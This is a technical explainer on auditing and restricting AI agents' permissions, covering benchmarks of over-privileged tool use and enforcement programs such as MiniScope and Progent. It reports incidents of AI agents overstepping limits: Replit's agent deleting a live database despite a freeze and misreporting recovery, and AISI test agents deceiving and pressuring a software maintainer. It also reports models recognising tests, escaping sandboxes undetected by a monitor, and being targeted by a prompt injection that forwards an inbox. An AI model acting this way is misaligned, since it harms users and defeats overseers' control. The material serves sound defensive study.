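Choosing a broad tool is a fault only if a narrower one would have done the job. The 544 scenarios of ToolPrivBench, the benchmark in which Yang and colleagues compared eleven models, therefore depend on every narrow tool being sufficient. To check this, the researchers first had two language models judge from each tool's description whether it could complete the task alone, and the tool passed only if both agreed that it could. Two people with experience in AI safety then reviewed each scenario and discarded it if a narrow tool fell short, if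 only a broad tool could do the job, or if the difference in privilege was unclear. Because the tools are simulated, these checks show only that the tools are sufficient as described, but the tested models also had only the descriptions to judge by.

The benchmark's main measure is the share of scenarios in which a model uses a broad tool while it still has an untried narrow one. This share ranged from 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. GPT-5.2 (9.7%), Kimi K2.5 (21.0%), DeepSeek-v3.2 (31.8%) and Qwen3.5-397B (33.3%) fell in between.

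How often models used overly broad tools also depended on the kind of excess. Qwen3.5-397B used a broad tool in 46% of the scenarios where doing so skipped a validation or approval step, 42% of those where it involved administrator rights, and 13% of those where it affected more users or systems than necessary. Most of the other models showed a similar pattern, so an administrator with many excess tools could reasonably start with those that skip validation or approval.

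Many of these choices followed an error. The benchmark's temporary errors affected only the first call to each narrow tool, so retrying the same tool would have worked. GPT-5.2 started with a broad tool in only 5 scenarios, but switched to a broad tool in 13 scenarios after trying one narrow tool, and in 35 after trying two.

Measuring the effect of errors properly requires running the same scenarios without them. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) did this with three small models in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* Qwen3-8B used a broad tool in 8.1% of scenarios when everything worked, and did so prematurely in 56.6% when the narrow tools failed once. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the figures were 6.1% and 63.4%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figure was 12.9% in both conditions. A tester who runs an agent only on a fully working copy of the company's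 systems could therefore badly underestimate how often it will use a broad tool unnecessarily during an outage.

Ordinary safety training doesn't reliably reduce premature broad-tool use. Yang and colleagues tested a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to refuse harmful requests. Its score for harmful behaviour was 6.7%, down from 41.9% for the original model, but its rate of premature broad-tool use was 60.7%, up from 50.4%. The two problems seem largely separate, since a request to update a calendar is harmless whichever tool the model uses. Training that directly targeted least privilege worked better, lowering Qwen3-8B's rate, but only to 27.0% of scenarios.

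### Telling the model how powerful each tool is

A model might choose broad tools because it can't easily tell which ones are broad. To test this, Parkinson and colleagues reran all 544 scenarios on eight models in October 2026. They labeled each tool's description with its class of privilege (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. For instance, a tool that changes an employee's manager through the normal personnel system had a cost of 3, and one that writes directly to the employee database had a cost of 8. In other runs, the models received a general instruction to prefer the least privilege and to retry at the same level after an error, either alone or with the labels.

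The researchers also corrected a weakness in the benchmark's main measure, which does not count the use of a broad tool if the agent has already tried each narrow one once. The broad tool was still unnecessary in those cases, because a second call to any narrow tool would have worked. The table gives the original measure first, then the share of scenarios in which the model used a broad tool at any point.

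| Model | Premature use, no help | Any use, no help | Any use, labels | Any use, labels and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.4% | 87.7% | 85.5% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6% | 70.4% | 66.7% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 77.2% | 73.0% | 39.3% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 62.9% | 71.3% | 51.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 87.3% | 76.5% | 57.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9% | 12.9% | 3.9% | 2.0% |
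| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 16.0% | 9.7% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 7.9% | 5.9% | 3.3% |

The first two columns differ widely. Kimi K2.5 used a broad tool it didn't need in seven-eighths of the scenarios, yet it seems fairly restrained by the original measure.

Labels alone reduced premature use on every model that had much room to improve, by about half on Qwen3.5-397B. But they mostly changed the order in which a model tried its tools. In one scenario, Qwen3.5-397B had to publish an article. Without help, it called one narrow tool, got an error and switched to a broad one. With labels, it tried all three narrow tools, got three errors and then used the same broad tool. With labels and the instruction, it called the first narrow tool again, which worked.

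A control label in the same format, stating a typical response time, did not reduce premature use on any model, so the benefit came from the privilege information. When Parkinson and colleagues replaced 30% of the values in the privilege labels with random numbers, the two Qwen models they tested kept most of the improvement. Slightly wrong labels may therefore still help, but the result also suggests that a model would follow a misleading label. Labels for an untrusted server would have to come from someone other than its developer.

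Low rates of broad-tool use sometimes meant that the model had stopped before finishing the task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only 19.9% of the tasks without help, because it usually tried each narrow tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. This is safe but not very useful to the user. Labels reduced Llama's completion rate from 82.0% to 45.2%, partly because the model began calling tools that didn't exist. A dynamic test of permissions should therefore record whether the agent finished its tasks, because an agent that does nothing may otherwise score well.

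The two studies also report different rates for some models, even though they used the same scenarios and scripted errors. Llama-3.1-8B's rate of premature use was 55.9% in the first study and 12.9% in the second, while DeepSeek-v3.2's was 31.8% in the first and 18.6% in the second. Parkinson and colleagues point to differences in how the models ran and in the order of the tools. A published rate may therefore not apply to an administrator's own agent.

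### Do skills keep an agent within limits?

A skill's instructions often state what the agent should and shouldn't do. In *FORTIS*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether ten models respect such limits. They wrote 60 skills and 174 tools for email, online shopping and file management, and assigned each one of five privilege levels, which the models could not see. In the first test, the model chose one of 20 skills for each of 600 requests. In the second, it received a skill's full instructions and chose tools for 1,543 requests from all the tools in that field, including those the skill did not permit.

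Between 35.5% and 52.7% of the answers failed in the first test, and between 45.2% and 66.6% failed in the second. Most failures were overly broad choices, but some were empty or unreadable answers, which made up about a third of GPT-5.4's failures in the second test. The second test's range is 43.8% to 61.2% if only overly broad choices are counted.

These rates are probably somewhat too high. The second test counts an answer as over-privileged if it includes any tool outside the reference set, even one no more powerful than the tools in that set. The models also only named their chosen tools without running them, so they had no chance to notice and correct a poor choice.

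Still, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose a broader tool than the task needed in 2.6% of ToolPrivBench's scenarios, compared with 56.0% of the requests in the second FORTIS test. The design of the tools probably explains much of the difference. Many of ToolPrivBench's broad tools have names like admin_force_hierarchy_change, which make them easy for a cautious model to avoid. In FORTIS, a broad tool is often more convenient, because it needs fewer arguments or does several steps at once. Li and colleagues report failure rates of up to 92% where the broad option looked easier and up to 96% where a request came close to the limits stated in the skill.

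A static checker should therefore count every action an agent's permissions allow, even if a skill's instructions forbid it. If the support agent has mail_send and a skill that tells it only to draft replies, it can still send mail.

### What this means for permissions left in place

The agents in these experiments used excess permissions while trying to carry out ordinary requests, without anyone attacking them. An administrator therefore can't justify leaving such a permission in place merely because strangers can't reach the agent.

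The rates do not predict how often a deployed agent will misuse a permission. Every scenario contained a tempting alternative, and in ToolPrivBench every narrow tool failed at least once, which would be unusual at most companies. Newer models may also be more careful. But with the best combination of labels and instructions, Qwen3.5-397B still used broad tools in 39.3% of scenarios. Removing the broad tools would have cut that rate to zero, and the model could still have completed every task by calling a narrow tool twice. In real use, however, a narrow tool may stay broken for hours, and an agent without broad tools would have to wait or hand the task to a person. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that visible privilege labels complement enforcement outside the model but can't replace it.

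### What 300 clean runs establish

Suppose a tester gives the support agent 300 tickets, drawn at random from the kind it will handle, and it never misuses a tool. If the true failure rate is q and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − q)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of q at which that chance falls to 5%:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If a test of n runs produces no failures, the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate is roughly 3/n, or about 1% for 300 runs. If the true rate were any higher, more than 95% of such tests would have included at least one failure.

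| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound | Failures this allows in 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The true rate could be far below the bound, or even zero. But if one possible failure is exporting the customer list, the shop can't tolerate even one such failure, and testing alone would take tens of thousands of runs to give much reassurance.

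The sample also has to include the conditions that cause failures. Suppose errors affect 1% of tickets, and the agent misuses a broad tool only after an error, half the time. The overall misuse rate is then 0.5%, and a random sample of 300 tickets has about a 22% chance (0.995³⁰⁰) of showing no misuse. If the tester makes a tool fail on every ticket, misuse will appear almost immediately. Deliberately choosing difficult conditions is a good way to find faults, but the resulting misuse rate no longer describes ordinary use.

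It is also easy to run tests that aren't independent. Running one ticket 300 times tests how consistently the model handles that ticket, and 300 tickets written from the same template may all fail to expose the same weakness.

The bound does not hold when attackers choose the inputs. A phrase that makes the agent misbehave might appear in one ordinary ticket in a million, so the tester would almost certainly never see it, but an attacker who discovers it can put it in every ticket. An attacker who hasn't found such a phrase can still benefit from sending many tickets. If each hostile ticket independently has a 1% chance of working, a rate that 300 clean runs cannot rule out, 300 of them have about a 95% chance of at least one success.

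Revoking a permission prevents any action that depends on it, whatever the model does. If the support agent's database account can't change orders, the agent can't change one through that account, whatever instructions a ticket contains. A tester can confirm this with a single dynamic test that calls the operation directly and checks that the service rejects the call. The service's access rules determine the result, so the tester doesn't need to sample the model's choices.

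This works only if no other route gives the same authority. An administrator might revoke the right to export customer records, but an agent that can read any order could still collect them one at a time. Another credential on the host computer might permit the export. Finding these routes requires the same list of effective authority that a static check starts from, so an error in that list can make a revoked permission look safer than it is.

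### When the model recognises a test

Sampling also assumes that the agent will behave the same way in service as it does in the test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models before release, has found that this assumption is becoming harder to make. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

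*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings by 凤凰网科技, states that in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated. It also reports that Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it, and that OpenAI found its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after they were told a monitor was watching.

There is evidence that models can behave differently when they are aware of being tested. Hobbhahn (2025) reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that, in experiments, removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced such behaviour. O'Brien explains in *Evaluation Awareness* that a model may also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. In both cases, the test makes the model look safer than it is.

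In the worst case, a model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test and never suspects one in service. If it suspects a test in 96% of 300 runs, only 12 runs are informative, and the upper bound on its failure rate in service rises from 1% to about 22%. The real effect is probably much smaller, since a model may suspect a test without changing its behavior, and may also suspect one in service.

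A monitor can also miss what an agent does during a test. AISI asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes while an automated monitor reviewed their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, according to 凤凰网科技, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes occurred in about 16% of all runs. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the cases that needed the most complicated steps. Still, a company that uses an automated monitor to review test logs can't assume that the agent behaved safely whenever the monitor raised no alarm.

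Checking credentials avoids both problems because no model is running. A database account permits the same operations whether or not the agent suspects it is being tested.

### The Replit database deletion

Two incidents show how the methods might have worked in practice. The first involved Replit, whose AI agent builds software on request. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported in public posts that the agent had deleted the live database of an application he was building with it, although he had told it to make no changes without his approval. The agent also wrongly reported that the data could not be recovered. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted data from the live database. He called this unacceptable and announced that Replit would separate development and live databases.

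A configuration review could have shown that the agent was able to delete live data and that only a written instruction prohibited this. It's less clear that a checker would have flagged this permission as excessive. An agent that builds an application needs to change a database, and Replit's remedy suggests that this agent had only the live one to change. A checker that compared the permissions the agent had with those it needed might have passed this one. As with Gmail's combined scope for drafting and sending, the excess came from how the platform had divided up access. A reviewer would have had to ask which data the agent needed to change, as well as which operations it needed to perform.

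Once Lemkin had ordered a freeze, the agent's task didn't require changing any database. A temporary switch to read-only access would have enforced the order, but only Replit could have built that switch into its platform.

A dynamic test might also have found the problem, but probably not with ordinary tasks, since Lemkin had used the agent for about a week, through many harmless sessions, before the deletion. A tester would have needed to order a freeze on a copy of the system, give the agent some reason to violate the freeze, and then inspect the database directly. The agent's mistaken report about recovery is a good reason not to rely on an agent's own account.

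### AISI's test with live internet access

The second incident happened during a dynamic test in July 2026, when AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the runs took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the test. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

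To measure the models' full abilities, AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block misuse, and the agents did not break out of their sandbox.

A configuration review would have shown both of these choices, but AISI already knew about them. The review would have been more useful for comparing the agents' access with what their task required. The agents had internet access so that they could download tools for the challenge. They did not need to create accounts, contact strangers or contribute to public projects, so all of those abilities were excessive for the task. AISI had accepted the risk with earlier models and says it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models became more capable. Repeating the review for each new model would have brought the decision up again.

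GitHub is both a source of tools and the site of the most serious attempt, so a rule based on the finding would have had to allow downloads from GitHub and block posting to it. Allowing the whole site would have left open the route used in that attempt.

A review of how the agents could influence one another might also have identified the public internet as a problem, because all of them could read and write to it, like the support agent's shared queue. Each run had its own virtual machine, but one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts and materials it had left behind. The 122 runs were therefore not fully independent.

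Running the agents showed that a model would deceive a stranger to finish its task, which no configuration file could have shown. It also showed a difference between models. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none, but they had only 44 runs in total, or about nine each, and nine runs without such an action are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28%.

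Some of the causes resemble those in ToolPrivBench. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable unless it went beyond the intended task. In other runs, the agent went outside the task even though it had what it needed. In a separate test that was accidentally impossible to solve, AISI found that a model had run code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. Checking beforehand that a task has a solution takes little effort and would remove one reason for an agent to try other routes.

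AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed the scenario was fictional. This makes the test harder to interpret, because an agent may behave better than usual if it suspects an evaluation, or worse if it thinks real people are part of an exercise.

The incident also shows that a dynamic test needs its own permission check before it starts. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic only after the agents had acted, and the test itself had no live monitoring. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that by October AISI had tightened internet access, added live monitoring, changed how it designs its evaluations, and resumed most of them. According to a later AISI analysis of the incident, published the same month (AISI, 2026), these changes follow the principle that a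 test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

### Which method finds which fault

The table assumes that the static checker can read the agent's configuration, its credential policies and a written statement of its purpose. It also assumes that the dynamic test runs the agent on a few hundred tasks in an isolated copy of the systems it uses.

| Fault | Static check | Dynamic test |
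|---|---|---|
| A tool outside the agent's purpose that it seldom uses | Finds it | Usually misses it, because the log contains no call |
| A credential that permits more than its tool uses | Finds it if the service publishes what the credential permits | Misses it unless the tester calls the service directly |
| A tool that does more than its description | Finds it only with the source code, and not always then | Finds it if a task triggers the behaviour and the monitor records it |
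| A permission that one particular task does not need | Has to guess at the task | Can compare runs with and without the action |
| A model that prefers broad tools | Shows that the choice exists | Estimates how often the model makes it |
| Misuse of a tool after an error | Shows that the tool is available | Finds it if the tester makes other tools fail |
| A dangerous combination of needed tools | Lists possible paths, many of them harmless | Confirms some paths but cannot clear the rest |
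| Misuse in fewer than one task in 1,000 | Rules it out if no route permits the operation | Probably misses it |
| Misuse that stops when the model suspects a test | Is unaffected when it reads credentials and policies | May miss it completely |
| A platform that offers only broad permissions | Shows the breadth, but may count it as needed | Shows harm only if a run happens to cause it |

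## Should a flagged permission be removed, narrowed or put behind a condition?

Removing a flagged permission takes the tool or credential away from the agent. Narrowing it replaces the tool or credential with one that permits less. Putting it behind a condition leaves the permission in place but allows calls only in certain circumstances, such as after a person approves them.

The right response depends mostly on the standard used to judge the permission excessive. The administrator can usually remove a permission that lies outside the agent's purpose, but a permission that only some tasks need should be put behind a condition. Narrowing suits credentials that combine operations the agent needs with others it doesn't.

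### The support agent, step by step

Suppose the shop wants the support agent to draft replies and send each one after an employee approves it. The administrator removes the shell, replaces the database account with one that can only read orders, and requires approval before mail_send. The table shows the agent's effective authority after each step. The last column counts the paths from a stranger's text, through private data, to an outward channel the agent can use without an employee's approval.

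| Step | Operations the agent can perform alone | Operations that need approval | Unused database rights | Unapproved paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original configuration | 9, plus anything else the shell can do | 0 | 0 | 27 |
| Remove the shell | 6 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Replace the database account | 6 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Require approval before mail_send | 5 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Also remove web_fetch and ticket_delete | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

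With the shell gone, replacing the database account removes only the two unused rights. If the administrator had replaced the account first, the count would have dropped from nine to seven, because until then the agent could use both rights through the shell.

Requiring approval before mail_send leaves four paths open, all through web_fetch. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents by design look for another route after a refusal, so an approval step on one outward channel may push the agent towards another. The change in the last row of the table closes the web_fetch route.

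If the shop wanted only drafts, the administrator should simply remove mail_send, because an employee who sends a draft has already approved it.

### Deleting actions or making them conditional

Wu and colleagues compared deleting an action with putting it behind a condition, using the 95 over-privileged skills that SkillScope had correctly identified. To write a condition, SkillScope compares the requests that justified the action with those that didn't. For a skill that can send a report to Telegram, the condition might be that the user has asked to send or synchronise the report. SkillScope adds this condition to the skill's written instructions. If the action is in a script, SkillScope also splits the script so that the agent can run the rest separately.

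When Wu and colleagues deleted the flagged actions, only 144 of 249 legitimate tasks (58%) still worked. Putting conditions on those actions instead kept all 249 working, and 236 produced equivalent output. But 13 of the 95 skills still did something excessive during at least one task. Of the 472 cases recorded before this repair in which an action went beyond a particular task, 54 remained. The repaired skills did about as well in four commercial coding agents, where between 27 and 38 of the original 279 excessive actions still occurred.

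Deletion broke so many tasks because SkillScope flags an action if it goes beyond what even one task needs, although another task may need it. The result is therefore weak evidence for keeping permissions that fall entirely outside an agent's purpose. The test may also overstate how well the conditions work, since the 249 tasks appear to be the ones SkillScope generated earlier and used to write the conditions. Differently worded requests could well break more of the repaired skills or get past more of the conditions.

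Wu and colleagues attribute the remaining excess to some scripts that didn't split cleanly and some skills in which the agent missed the condition among the surrounding instructions. The second problem affects any condition that exists only as text for the model to read. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recounts a case in which a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to.

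### Enforcing conditions outside the model

A more reliable arrangement puts a separate program between the model and its tools. The program checks each call against fixed rules and refuses those that break them, regardless of the model's input or reasoning. It can also hold the credentials so the agent never sees them. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan argues for this kind of prevention, reasoning that an agent cannot misuse a credential that is absent from its context. Administrators often have to add such a program themselves. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited agent frameworks and found that they let developers choose an agent's tools but did not authorise individual calls by default.

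*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes a program of this kind that works with OAuth scopes. The agent starts with no permissions. For each request, it submits a plan of the calls it intends to make, and MiniScope works out the smallest set of scopes that covers them. If the user hasn't already granted those scopes, MiniScope prompts them to allow the scopes once, for the session or always, or to refuse. The agent receives only a session token. MiniScope checks every call against the granted scopes and attaches the real credential if the call passes.

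Finding the smallest set is harder than it sounds, because several scopes may permit the same call. In Google Calendar, this is true of 24 of the 37 methods. Suppose one call needs either scope X, which permits 5 methods, or scope Y, which permits 8, and a second call needs Y. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately would grant both X and Y, although Y alone is enough. MiniScope therefore minimises

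Σ cost(v) · x(v)

where x(v) is 1 if the user grants scope v and 0 otherwise, and at least one granted scope must cover each planned call. The cost of a scope is the number of methods it permits. This always gives an answer, but where two sufficient scopes each permit something the other doesn't, as Xu found to be common in Microsoft Graph, the answer depends on the decision to count methods. A developer can substitute a different cost, for example one that penalises writing more than reading.

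Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on invented requests for ten real services, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. MiniScope added 1% to 6% to the running time. A language model doing the same job took far longer and often chose scopes that were too broad, though newer models would probably choose better. MiniScope's main drawback is that it interrupts the user. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, 18% to 60% of requests needed confirmation, depending on how cautious the simulated user was.

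The evaluation did not measure how many attacks MiniScope stops. MiniScope gives no protection within a scope the user has granted, so an agent with permission to send mail could still send it to the wrong person. Preventing that requires rules about a call's arguments as well as its name.

*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) uses such rules. In its main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. A language model writes the first policy from this request alone, and the policy permits only a search for that email. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to Slack, so the model proposes a wider policy that also allows reading mail and posting to Slack. When the agent learns that the user's Slack name is alice, the model proposes a narrower policy that allows posts only to alice. One of the recent messages contains an instruction to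 forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Progent blocks the attempt because no rule allows send_email.

A solver, like the one that Amazon uses to compare access policies, decides whether each new policy P′ is narrower than the old policy P. If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, the change takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Any other change needs approval, so an attacker who misleads the policy-writing model can't widen the agent's permissions unless a person or an automatic setting approves the change.

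Progent reduced the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of hostile instructions hidden in data, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB, another benchmark. In these tests the researchers automatically approved every wider policy, to represent a careless user. The low rates are therefore evidence that the model wrote good rules, but little evidence of how well the approval step works. Keeping the first policy unchanged worked nearly as well on AgentDojo, where 2.5% of attacks succeeded. When a careful person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded, and only 6% of the changes needed a decision. Most of the tests used GPT-4o, an old model that is easy to mislead. With Claude Sonnet 4, 6.8% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.5% with it.

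A defence can also have a low attack rate and still leave permissions open, because it checks only the calls that the agent proposes. In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) therefore test each defence on calls that the agent never made. In one banking task, the agent has to raise a scheduled rent payment, and *Ajar* tests whether the defence would also allow a change that redirects a different payment to an attacker. The five defences, including Progent and Claude Code's auto mode, left widely different amounts of privilege open. Two left almost the same amount open, but the agent completed 37 percentage points more of the legitimate tasks with one than with the other. An administrator can use the same method by listing the calls that the support agent should never make and submitting each one to the checking program before deployment.

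### Using a static check to write the first policy

A static check can supply much of what these programs need at the start. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes AgenTRIM, which verifies tool interfaces offline and then filters the tools at each step of a task. MiniScope's solver can also run alone as a static check. Zhu and colleagues used it to compare the permissions that ChatGPT and Claude connectors requested with those their tools required, and found six configurations that requested more than necessary. For example, ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested access to 50 methods when 32 would have been enough.

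In Progent, the findings would go into what Shi and colleagues call a generic policy, a set of fixed rules that applies to every task. A policy written for a particular task cannot allow a call that the generic policy forbids. The administrator could forbid every operation that the check found to be outside the support agent's purpose, such as ticket_delete, in case a later update brings the tool back.

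Generic rules that allow calls need more care, because they also override the task policy. If the administrator's generic policy allows order_read for any order, a task policy can't restrict it to the order in the current ticket. Leaving order_read out of the generic policy is safer, because the task policy can then set that limit.

The solver's test can miss an attack that uses mail_send. Suppose the current policy lets the agent email any address, and a malicious ticket causes the policy-writing model to permit only the attacker's address. The new policy is narrower, so it takes effect without approval. The administrator can avoid this by narrowing the tool itself, so that mail_send accepts a ticket number instead of an address and looks up the customer who opened that ticket. Neither the agent nor the policy-writing model could then choose the address.

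### Services that offer only broad permissions

Some services don't offer a permission as narrow as the agent needs. Xu notes that listing a user's Google Analytics accounts takes one method, but the narrowest scope that allows it, analytics.readonly, covers 73. Similarly, the Gmail scope for drafting emails also permits sending them, and the capabilities that SmartThings gave to smart-home apps were broader than the apps needed.

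An administrator can still narrow what the agent can do by putting a small server between it and the service. The server holds the broad credential and offers only the operation the agent needs. The credential keeps its other rights, but the agent can't use them unless it can read the credential some other way, such as through a shell. Somebody has to write and maintain the server, though.

*Beyond OAuth* proposes replacing broad scopes with permissions derived from each task. In its tests, the system allowed every legitimate task and blocked every hostile call. But *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that a task description can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt could lead to requests for more access than the user intended.

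If removing or narrowing the permission isn't practical, AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends temporary credentials and access rules that tighten for sensitive data or risky operations. These measures limit how long the agent has the excess permission and when it can use it.

### Approval requests that people stop reading

Requiring a person's approval is the easiest condition to add, but people often approve requests without judging them. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers who used Claude Code for a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

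The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. But the decline within a session is hard to explain that way, and reports from real use also show problems with user review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that such problems had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned approval off. In 31, the request didn't show what the command would do. For instance, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets whatever code the file contains run.

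Fewer approval requests don't necessarily produce better decisions. Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who were asked about every action let through 96 of 238 excessive ones (40%). Another group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They saw about 11 requests each instead of 18, but let through 133 of the 199 excessive actions that they were asked about (67%).

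The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because people who chose "never" for a kind of action weren't asked about it. Also, some of the excessive actions were mild, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight. Still, this group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most of the decisions the rules were meant to settle. The "never" rules blocked all 31 excessive actions they covered.

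Another option is to have a model review the requests. In Anthropic's study, Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, much more than the testers did, though Anthropic was testing its own product. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that a model reviewer was often the only alternative to constant approval that commercial agents offered, and users may have little control over it.

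Restricting what the agent can reach reduces the number of approval requests without relying on anyone's judgement. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reported 84% fewer requests in Claude Code when commands inside a sandbox could run without approval. This is safe only if the sandbox is set up correctly, which a static check can examine. The sandbox also needs upkeep because each new capability has to be configured, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges.

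Requiring approval for every email the support agent sends could mean hundreds of nearly identical requests a day. If mail_send can write only to the customer who opened the ticket, and the agent can read only that customer's records, there is little an ordinary reply could leak. The shop could then require approval only for unusual replies, such as those that promise a refund. The approval request should show the customer's name, the full text and the source of any order details. An employee who sees only the text can't tell whether the order belongs to another customer. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes the general problem, in which the information needed to judge an action lies outside the action.

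### A release rule

A company that checks many agents needs to decide in advance which findings stop a deployment. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a similar rule for single actions. The rule denies an action, allows it or sends it to a person, depending on whether the action is reversible and how much damage it could do. Sharma and colleagues weight unneeded calls by similar criteria, from 1 for a reversible action that affects only the user to 27 for an irreversible one that affects money or other people.

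Adding up such weights in a release rule would be a mistake, because 27 trivial findings would count as much as one unauthorised payment. It makes more sense to base the decision on the worst finding. Sharma and colleagues also give unneeded reading the lowest weight, which seems too lenient for customer records, since nobody can undo a leak.

The following rule is one reasonable way to apply these ideas before deployment.

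| Decision | Findings |
|---|---|
| Block deployment | A shell or other open-ended tool outside the purpose. A credential that the agent can read and that permits more than the agent needs. An irreversible operation outside the purpose that affects money, private data or other people. A confirmed path for data theft that nothing outside the model interrupts. |
| Require a named person's acceptance | An irreversible operation that the purpose needs. Excess that the service doesn't let anyone separate. A tool or credential whose powers nobody could establish. A path that the checker suspects but nobody has confirmed. Any safeguard that depends on written instructions or on routine approvals. |
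| Record only | Credential rights that the agent has no way to use. Reversible excess that involves no private data and affects nobody else. |

The rule blocks a release over a data-theft path only after someone has confirmed the path, because most warnings from simple combination checks turned out to be wrong. Developers would soon bypass a check that kept blocking releases over false alarms. If a coding agent needs a shell to do its job, someone would have to accept that permission instead of the rule blocking it, and that person should ask what else is on the machine.

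The support agent's original configuration has several flagged permissions, including shell access and the ability to export customer records. After all the steps in the first table, only mail_send remains flagged, and someone needs to accept its risk because a sent email can't be recalled. The head of customer support would be better placed to do this than the administrator who connected the tool, since support staff will have to deal with the customer if a reply goes wrong. The acceptance should state the reason and expire on a fixed date, or sooner if the agent's tools, credentials or purpose change.
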